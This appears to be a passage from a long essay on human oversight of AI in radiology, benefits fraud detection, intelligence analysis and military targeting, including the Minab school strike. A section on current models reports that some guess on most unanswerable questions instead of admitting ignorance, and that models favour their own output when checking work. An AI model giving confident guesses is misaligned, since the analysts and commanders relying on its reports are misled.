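Studies in radiology have produced both alarming and encouraging results. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in a working breast-screening program. It randomly assigned women to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to a new one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the new procedure, in which software sorted the scans by risk, one radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk, and two read the rest. The radiologists also saw the software's findings. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found a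 false-positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups.

The later results are better still. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that the new procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual one, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that both the software and the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of these, a difference that was not statistically significant but met the trial's standard for showing that the new procedure was no worse.

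The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the software's advice is wrong. MASAI measured the results of a whole program in which the advice was usually right, and it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes. They may have been as easy to mislead as the radiologists in the Dratsch study. The Swedish program could still rely on radiologists and software together because the trial compared their results with those of the old procedure.

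In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, but it takes more labor than MASAI's procedure because two people still read every scan.

### What separated the better results from the failures

The table compares the six cases on three conditions.

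| Case | Evidence apart from the software's output | What happened to news of errors | Could the affected person object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Little, since staff used the same rules and often the same averaged wages | Appeal rulings did not stop it | Yes, but many learned of the finding too late |
| Robodebt | Usually no reviewer to look at any | The department disregarded tribunal rulings | Yes, and many won |
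| Dutch childcare benefits | The application, but no reasons for the score | Authorities hid information or misled parliament | Barely |
| Pretrial scores | The court file and a hearing | Judges see only one kind of mistake | Yes, usually through a lawyer |
| Allegheny County | The call and the original records | Investigators visited the families whose calls went forward | Played no part in the result |
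| MASAI | The scan itself | Researchers counted later cancers in both groups | Played no part in the result |

Independent evidence and feedback were associated with better results, although six cases can't prove causation. The judges had plenty of evidence, but their feedback was one-sided. Robodebt's managers got accurate feedback from the tribunal but were free to ignore it, so feedback helps only if somebody has to act on it.

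Caseload probably matters too, but none of these sources measured how long reviewers spent on each case. According to Information Age, Robodebt started as many reviews in a week as staff had once handled in a year, too many for a staff of the old size to check. MASAI shows that a program can safely reduce the work per case if it has tested which cases need less attention.

People had the right to **complain, sue or appeal** in two of the three failures. It did not prevent the harm, but it eventually helped to end it. A claimant's appeal exposed the fault in MiDAS, and a lawsuit preceded the shutdown. In Australia, recipients won hundreds of appeals before the government conceded. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, argues that Australian law now handles individual grievances about benefits well but still fails to deal adequately with systemic harm. Even so, he could make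 his own 2017 ruling only because one recipient had contested a debt.

### Which of these conditions survive on a classified network?

Access to independent evidence carries over best to classified work. Intelligence agencies have many separate sources, and secrecy itself doesn't stop an officer from opening the original satellite image or intercepted call. The Allegheny screeners had this kind of access. But an officer may lack clearance for the source that contradicts the folder, and software that combines every feed on one screen makes people less likely to look at the originals. The screeners had also learned to do the job without the tool, an advantage that will become less common as the armed forces recruit analysts who have always worked with language models.

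Feedback is weakened much more. Images taken after a strike can show that the warehouse's roof collapsed, but they may not show whether the building held missile fuel or food. In breast screening, a missed cancer eventually causes symptoms, and the patient returns to a hospital. Choosing the wrong building produces no such signal inside the system, and the strike may destroy the evidence. Judges face a similar gap in feedback, but here the gap hides errors of acting, because the people who could show that the strike was a mistake may be dead.

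Secrecy adds to this problem. Relatives, aid workers or journalists may know within hours what the building was, but they don't know which software suggested it or who approved it. The officer who does know may never see their account. Troops who later capture the site could sometimes establish the truth, but in most air campaigns troops don't reach every target.

Caseloads can stay manageable on classified networks, since commanders decide how many targets to pursue and how many people review them. But outside pressure to keep caseloads reasonable disappears, because the number of folders per reviewer in a targeting cell is secret, whereas journalists and courts could count Robodebt's notices. A commander could copy Sweden's MASAI program and give less attention to targets that the software rates as safe. But MASAI had outcome data showing that its low-risk group really was low-risk, and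 a targeting cell without such data would be guessing that the software's ratings were right.

People on a target list can't contest the decision to put them there. They don't know they are on the list, so they can't submit evidence that the decision is wrong. Survivors can protest after a strike, but they have no tribunal that can order the military to disclose the target folder. The fault in MiDAS came to light through a hearing at which a claimant could answer the accusation, and targeting has no equivalent step.

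Inspectors with security clearances would have to do some of that work, as they do for secret surveillance, but Robodebt is a warning against relying on them alone. The Ombudsman had legal powers and the subject was not classified, yet the investigation still depended on what officials chose to hand over. That same spring, the tribunal reached the right answer because people with their own records brought cases to it.

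### Is an armed force different from a benefits office?

A military officer could reasonably object that a targeting cell is nothing like an unemployment agency. Its staff train for years and know that a mistake can kill people. Military lawyers advise on planned strikes, whereas nobody checked whether an individual Robodebt notice was lawful before it went out. Several people examine an important target, and an officer who ignores procedure can be punished. Robodebt was also designed to save money by removing staff, while the Pentagon still requires trained people to approve a strike.

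Some of the evidence supports this reply. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as members of the public did. Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. On scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI but 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. With about three readers in each group, this is suggestive at most, and experience only partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but argues that it can't eliminate the bias.

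Legal review protects civilians when the facts given to the lawyer are correct. A lawyer who is told that a warehouse holds missile fuel can assess whether the expected harm is excessive, but is no better placed than the commander to know that a charity moved in two years ago. Lawyers spotted the central flaw in Robodebt before it began, but the scheme went ahead despite their advice.

Discipline can also work against good oversight. It makes people follow the procedure, which is valuable if the procedure tells them to look for separate evidence. Michigan's staff were following their procedure when they applied the software's rules to averaged wages. The contractor treated their reluctance to find fraud as a fault to correct, and a hurried commander could easily see a targeteer's hesitation the same way.

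The reply is most convincing for a planned target that several well-informed people have studied for weeks, and least convincing when there are a thousand targets in a day. Even for the planned target, training can't fully replace feedback. Radiologists become expert partly by learning which shadows turned out to be cancer. An officer who rarely learns what was inside the targeted buildings can serve for twenty years without gaining that kind of experience.

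## What does oversight mean when AI prepares the intelligence?

A commander who approves a strike makes a single decision, and a log can record when. Intelligence analysis has no single point of decision, because linguists, analysts and editors each handle part of the material, and their reports go to many readers, some of whom quote them in their own reports. A mistake can stay in the files for years before anyone acts on it, as an outdated record apparently did before the strike on the school at Minab.

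In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers can't inspect another country's missiles themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to look and to interpret what it finds. An officer who reads that a warehouse holds missile fuel is relying on everyone who handled the information earlier, and now on their software too. Stopping an error is harder than refusing a strike, because someone has to find and correct every report that repeated it.

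### From an intercepted call to a briefing

Suppose an agency has intercepted 400 phone calls that mention the warehouse and relies heavily on a language model to find out what the building holds. In one call, a man says that the oil has arrived but that he hasn't seen it. His word for oil can mean cooking oil or fuel.

| Step | Result | What drops out | What a reviewer can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
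| Translation | "The fuel has arrived, but I haven't seen it." | The other meaning of the word | The recording, if the reviewer knows the language |
| Selection | 12 relevant calls out of 400 | A call ordering flour for the same address | The 12 calls, and any others the reviewer thinks to search for |
| Summary | "Callers report fuel deliveries to the warehouse." | The caller's admission that he hadn't seen the fuel | Each sentence, against the call it cites |
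| Assessment | "The warehouse probably holds missile fuel." | Other explanations for the deliveries | The reasoning, and the summary behind it |
| Briefing | "Missile fuel is stored at the warehouse." | The word "probably" | Whatever the briefer can answer |

Human staff make all of these mistakes too. The main change is that when a model translates, selects and summarizes in one run, the analyst who writes the assessment may be the first person to read any of the material. The summary's fluent English gives the analyst no sign that the recording needs checking.

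Small losses also add up. If each of the five steps preserved the meaning 95 percent of the time, and failures at each step were independent, only 77 percent of reports would reach the briefing intact.

Selection is the hardest step to check. At three minutes a call, a linguist could listen to the 12 selected calls in 36 minutes, but the other 388 would take more than 19 hours, and saving those hours is the reason for using the software. If citizens' calls are among the 388, the law may also limit who can search them. The linguist could listen to a random 40 of the rejected calls in two hours, but that sample would have only a 10 percent chance of including the call about flour. Sampling across many reports can show how often the software discards something important, but it will usually miss any particular call.

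The commander at the end of the chain is in the worst position to check the intelligence. As The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out, the finished document usually omits the alternatives and source biases the analyst considered. The commander can question the briefer, but the briefer may know only what is in the document.

### Directive 203 and machine-written text

American intelligence agencies already have rules meant to prevent such losses. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates these agencies, sets nine tradecraft standards for sound analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Among other things, writers must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from judgment and assess plausible alternatives. The directive doesn't mention AI, but its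 standards apply to every analytic product, including those a machine drafted.

A language model can do well on sourcing, at least on paper, because it can attach a reference to every sentence. ODNI also asks for the age of the information and any possible deception. If readers saw that the database entry calling the warehouse a fuel depot was more than two years old, they would have a reason to ask for a new picture. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to take their description of an intelligence source from the source document and to explain any substantial change.

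Writers must also cite a source whenever a particular judgment depends on it, according to *Show Your Work*, Pangea Research's guide to the companion directive. An editor can ask an analyst which report changed their mind, but a model may attach a plausible reference to a claim that came from somewhere else, so the editor has to open the source and check whether it supports the sentence. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the physicians usually gave up a right answer when a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong one, which suggests that people often fail at this check.

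The directive assigns probability ranges to words that express uncertainty. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. A model can easily learn these words but may not use them accurately. An agency could test this by collecting 100 statements that the model called likely and counting how many were true, which should be between 55 and 80. The agency would have to find out whether each statement was true, though, and agencies often can't.

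The summary in the example breaks the rule on separating information from judgment. "Callers report fuel deliveries" reads like plain information, but it contains the model's judgment about what the caller's word meant.

AI could help most by suggesting alternative explanations. A model can list ten other uses for a warehouse in seconds, while a tired analyst might think of two. But a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether anyone seriously checked an alternative, such as a food store, against the evidence. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, worries that the technology will push analysts toward the most common interpretation. He recommends using several models together with human judgment. Using several models would help little with the warehouse if they were all given the same bad translation.

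Pfaff argues that current policy doesn't explain how to validate a machine's judgments or audit its influence. This slightly understates what Directive 203 covers. Under the directive, an editor can reject a badly supported report whoever or whatever wrote it, and writers must identify the methods behind their judgments, which could well include machine translation. But it doesn't require a record of which model produced the text, what the analyst asked for or which calls the software discarded. Pfaff wants agencies to separate AI contributions from human ones, describe the prompts and keep audit logs.

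The directive may also not cover a growing share of what officials read. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, AI platforms are beginning to let policymakers work with intelligence directly, without waiting for a finished report. No editor sees an answer that a model writes for one official, and it is unclear whether that answer counts as an analytic product.

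### How often current models guess

Tests from late 2026 show how today's models perform on some of these skills, although none of them used intelligence material.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. But when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it guessed 59 percent of the time at its maximum effort setting instead of admitting that it didn't know. At that rate, a model that knew 60 facts out of 100 would give about 24 wrong answers and admit that it didn't know the other 16. In late October the firm had measured rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

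An agency's choice of model can therefore greatly affect how often its analysts read a confident guess. These rates don't carry over directly to summaries, since a model summarizing a call has the text and should need to guess less. But a muffled word or an unexplained nickname also leaves the model without an answer, and an analyst needs to see that gap in the summary.

The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and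 struggled to pick out the key findings. An analyst who relied on first attempts would neglect alternatives, and one who struggled to pick out key findings could read the call about flour and leave it out of the summary.

The scores are rising fast, so these particular weaknesses may not last, but analysts on classified networks may have to wait for the improvements. CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. He wants to complete most acquisitions within six months, which is still long enough for a newer model to come out.

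### What the agencies have said

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, already circulates products that no person has touched. Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, described them in June 2025 in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Each one is labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only handled the distribution. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could ask more questions. He also said a human may need to double-check the output in targeting, warning and navigation safety.

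The label helps the first reader, but an analyst who copies the finding into another report may omit it. Readers also can't judge the product's reliability from the label unless they know the model's record. NGA has a pilot program for judging its models, and Whitworth announced that it had accredited two (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). A year later the new director, Michele Bredenkamp, promised a blueprint for an "AI first organization" that would also cover AI governance (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

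Public accounts differ on whether a person helped write the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency had generated the report the year before. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describe it as the work of AI alone. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from SCSP, which hosted Ellis's speech, calls it "AI-assisted". Ellis's published remarks don't resolve the disagreement. The difference matters for oversight because an AI-assisted report could have had a careful human author, while a fully automated one may have gone out without human review.

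Ellis was clearer about the plans, saying that AI "coworkers" will not do the analysts' thinking but will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgments are a report's main conclusions, so drafting them is a large part of the thinking. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft is also open to automation bias. An AI check against Directive 203 would catch missing citations and misused probability words, but it would be a weak check on substance, particularly if the same model wrote the draft, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

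Some current and former officials see a limit to what machines should do alone. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow", though in the same speech he promised to take "smart risks" and correct course along the way. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued at the SCSP event that analysts should be free to experiment as long as unrefined output doesn't reach policymakers. This is a sensible boundary for the CIA's drafts, but it depends on someone deciding when output is refined enough. NGA already sends some machine-made products to senior officials without a person handling them.

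### When an error seems to confirm itself

Circular reporting happens when several reports repeat one claim and the repetition looks like independent confirmation. Suppose one agency's model summarizes the call about oil as evidence of fuel at the warehouse. A second agency repeats the summary in its own report, and a clerk updates the target database from that report. When an analyst at the first agency asks the model whether anything supports the original summary, the model finds the second report and the database entry. The analyst counts three sources, but all three rest on the word of one man who hadn't seen the delivery.

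Counting the same call more than once can change a judgment a lot. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the building holds fuel, and that a report of fuel is three times as likely if fuel is there as if it isn't. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, which is "likely" under Directive 203. Three independent reports would raise them to 27 to 1, or 96 percent, which is "almost certain". An analyst who treats one call as three independent reports therefore moves up two steps on the directive's scale without any new evidence.

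Circular reporting is older than AI, and the usual remedy is to trace every claim back to its origin. Software could do this faster than people by following the citations, as long as each report kept them, even when paraphrasing. A single model can also create false agreement by mistranslating the same word as "fuel" in all 12 calls, so that 12 callers appear to be talking about fuel.

Training could make it even harder to trace a claim to its source. Whitworth said that NGA was starting to train commercial models on its own past reports. This should teach the models the agency's vocabulary and style, but they may also learn old mistakes. If a model repeats a mistake it learned in training, no citation links the mistake to the original report.

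### The case for letting AI read first

The best argument for AI is that without it nobody would look at most of the material. Whitworth said that NGA's models produce millions of detections a day. Looking at one million of them for ten seconds each would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. A model that wrongly discards one phone call in a hundred may still find far more than a staff that can listen to only one in twenty.

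Software can also be more consistent than people because it applies the same criteria to the last message of a night shift as to the first. NGA automated the processing of maritime safety messages and now sorts 1,100 a day. Whitworth reported 35 percent fewer data entry errors after the change. This is one of the few public figures from an intelligence agency about accuracy instead of speed, though sorting shipping notices is much easier than judging what a caller meant. In the same speech, Whitworth called telling combatants from noncombatants vital, then said the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models reach a conclusion.

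Intelligence professionals disagree about how AI's speed will affect analysis. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they know it if they don't change. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst with the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and easy reading make deeper understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely show up as immediate errors. If that is right, an agency could pass its routine quality checks for years while its analysts got worse at their jobs.

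AI might also make analysis easier to oversee. The Cipher Brief argues that analysts with good tools could record each step of their work, including the hypotheses they rejected, in a log that others can search and audit. In the warehouse example, the log could hold the original word for oil, the 388 discarded calls and the model's stated reason for discarding each one, which may not be the real reason. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and distribution at the same time. Agencies that did this would need such a log even more, because editors would have no finished draft to hold back and most of the checking would have to happen after people had started to use the intelligence.

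## What does the record of strikes show about human approval?

Four cases show how a wrong target can get past the people meant to stop it. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread correct data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 Patriot air defense batteries fired on aircraft their software had mislabeled, killing three British and American airmen. Israeli intelligence officers have described approving people on a machine-made list in about 20 seconds each, an account the Israeli military disputes. In February 2026 missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab that an American database still listed as part of a naval base. Official investigators published findings on the first two cases, but most of the public evidence on the other two comes from anonymous sources.

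### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar and other data to track aircraft and guide missiles, kept a recording, so Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the system had shown with what the crew remembered.

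The Aegis recording showed an aircraft that climbed steadily and sent a transponder code of the kind civilian planes use. The crew had to work out from the Aegis data what the aircraft was, and some of them told Captain Will Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending toward the ship and gaining speed. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used, and Fogarty's team thought an operator had probably picked up the military code of another plane on the ground there.

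The crew could have caught the mistake from their own equipment, but the large displays that the senior officers watched did not show altitude. A smaller readout showed it without indicating whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive readings during a gun battle with Iranian boats. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive.

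Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed. They blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously interpret the data as showing one. Kristen Dotterway offered a different explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and the old number had passed to a distant aircraft that really was descending. An officer who typed in the old number would have read out that aircraft's figures instead of the airliner's. If Dotterway is right, the data were accurate, but the system made it easy to confuse the two aircraft.

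David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat. He had a separate view of the plane, but the decision belonged to Rogers, and Carlson's doubts didn't change it in those few minutes.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software in the US Army's Patriot batteries classified objects largely by how they flew. On March 23 a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were its target and fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

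The crew also checked for a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal, which military aircraft carry a device to answer. The Tornado's device gave no reply, probably because it had failed. A missile would not have replied either, so the silence seemed to confirm the software's label. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment. The full equipment could have given the crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The board criticized the software's criteria for this type of missile as too broad. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognizing threats and neglected false alarms.

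The other fatal shootdown came on April 2, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the Patriot network had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, not fired, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched at once. Unlike in the Tornado shootdown, the system did not need a human's approval to fire, so a human was only "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

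The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a review of Patriot's performance released in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks on the areas Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

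At that ratio, if the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew who knew only that the software was right about 99.99 percent of friendly flights would have trusted those warnings far too much.

Engineers could read Patriot's criteria afterwards and tighten them. Newer AI models learn from examples instead of following written rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that nobody can reliably predict how such models will behave in conditions unlike their training data. The group accepts that AI has military value but is concerned about plans to extend autonomous targeting from air defense to cities and ground combat, where conditions vary much more.

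### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and spoke anonymously. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

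The officers said the army let staff rely on these lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name and approving dozens a day. The main check was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Staff didn't have to look at the raw intelligence behind the score.

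That check could catch very few of the errors the officers described, because most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

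The error rate also measures only whether the person belonged to an armed group. It does not cover harm to other people in the building, and the officers said the army often bombed suspected junior militants at home, with their families.

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that attacking it would be lawful.

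No public inquiry seems to have tested either account. There is some on-the-record evidence that Israel had a tool for finding suspects. In a recorded 2023 lecture reported by the Guardian, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of an armed group from the known ones. The officer added that people still made the decisions. But the 20-second and 10 percent figures come only from the six anonymous officers, who may have described their own work accurately but can't show how common that practice was across the army.

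### The school at Minab, 2026

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils there at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Reported death tolls for the strike on the Iranian school range from more than 150 to 182. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. A Washington Post article, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, cited Iranian state media for a toll of at least 175. By July, state media were reporting 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. A Bloomberg investigation in September put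 the toll lower, at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes the Bloomberg investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings it reports.

Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran on March 7 but gave no evidence, ProPublica reported. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. An American official told Bowman and colleagues that by March 11 a preliminary military assessment had put the United States at fault.

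The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Between 2013 and 2016, a wall went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained its own entrances. Satellite images showed a sports field painted on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American target database, still coded the school as part of the base. Just Security reports that officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images or intelligence. The warehouse that had become a food store is an invented example of the same error.

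An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The government therefore had the correct information for more than six years in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it.

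Some officials may also have been warned directly that their information was old. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In the Bloomberg account that Erfan summarizes, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Both accounts could be true if the alerts only gave the age of many records, while staff expected Maven to detect that this particular record was wrong. But the accounts imply different remedies. If CNN's sources are right, the main failure was that senior officials had the authority to dismiss a warning.

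### How much time did the reviewers have?

A fixed building doesn't create the kind of time pressure that Rogers faced. A former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people would also have reviewed such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly could ask for software to compare satellite images taken at different times, but reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to ask.

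Vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the operation's speed and scale. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and one person thought this could have overwhelmed the staff who keep the records current.

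The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Erfan. None of the civilian-harm staff reviewed the site before the strike. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated DIA label would not have exposed the error.

Just Security describes three missile hits in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents. The public does not know whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles arrived, or whether that was possible.

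### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error that is common in wartime but sometimes devastating. Albergotti reaches the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because an internet search could have found the school. Lawfare criticizes the Pentagon's own practices and also rejects the idea that AI's presence in the targeting process was the main problem.

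Several facts support this view. The DIA entry went out of date about a decade before the strike, and no language model wrote it. American forces made the same kind of mistake without modern AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on an outdated map. The CIA's director told Congress that year that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target with colleagues beforehand, but that the strike went ahead anyway.

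The evidence does not completely clear the software. The Post's sources said Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but did not say it suggested the school. Just Security argues that if Maven took in the old DIA label without checking it, the software may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence", though it didn't create the error.

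The argument about tempo applies whether or not a model chose the target. According to the Bloomberg account, Maven let staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Software may speed up preparing a strike much more than confirming what a building is used for. If it does, unchecked records pile up, and the commander has to wait for the checks or go ahead without them. With more than 1,000 targets in a day, even a small share of outdated records can cause several wrong strikes.

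It is uncertain whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. The wrong entry survived years of peacetime reviews, so more time alone might not have helped. Comparing a fresh image with an old one probably would have, and software can do that quickly. Erfan reports that after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The company says that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The new function suggests that an automatic check was feasible, although it might not have found this error.

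### The unpublished investigation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a higher-level investigation. The military typically does this to give investigators more independence, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and the findings can lead to disciplinary action. The findings nevertheless went to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

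On May 19 the head of Central Command told Congress the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July members of Congress were still asking for the results (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

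No final report seems to have come out by early December, so the public does not know who approved the school as a target, whether Maven nominated it, or how long anyone spent on it. The accounts disagree on what the planners thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the target list identified it as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

### The five tests applied

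The table uses the anonymous officers' description of Lavender. If the military is right that analysts independently examine every target, most of that column would change.

| Test | *Vincennes* | Patriot | Lavender, as the officers describe it | Minab, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Correct data, but the altitude trend was hard to see | A wrong label and little else | A name on a list, with no need to see the evidence | An outdated label; the correction sat in another tool |
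| Time | Under four minutes, during a battle | About a minute for the Tornado; almost none for the F/A-18 | About 20 seconds | Possibly years, but the time spent is unknown |
| Skill | Trained crew who misread the data under stress | Little training in false alarms | Hardly relevant to so brief a check | Unknown |
| Independence | Separate evidence, which expectation distorted | Weak, since silence fitted the wrong label | Almost none | Fresh images existed, but planners apparently did not use them |
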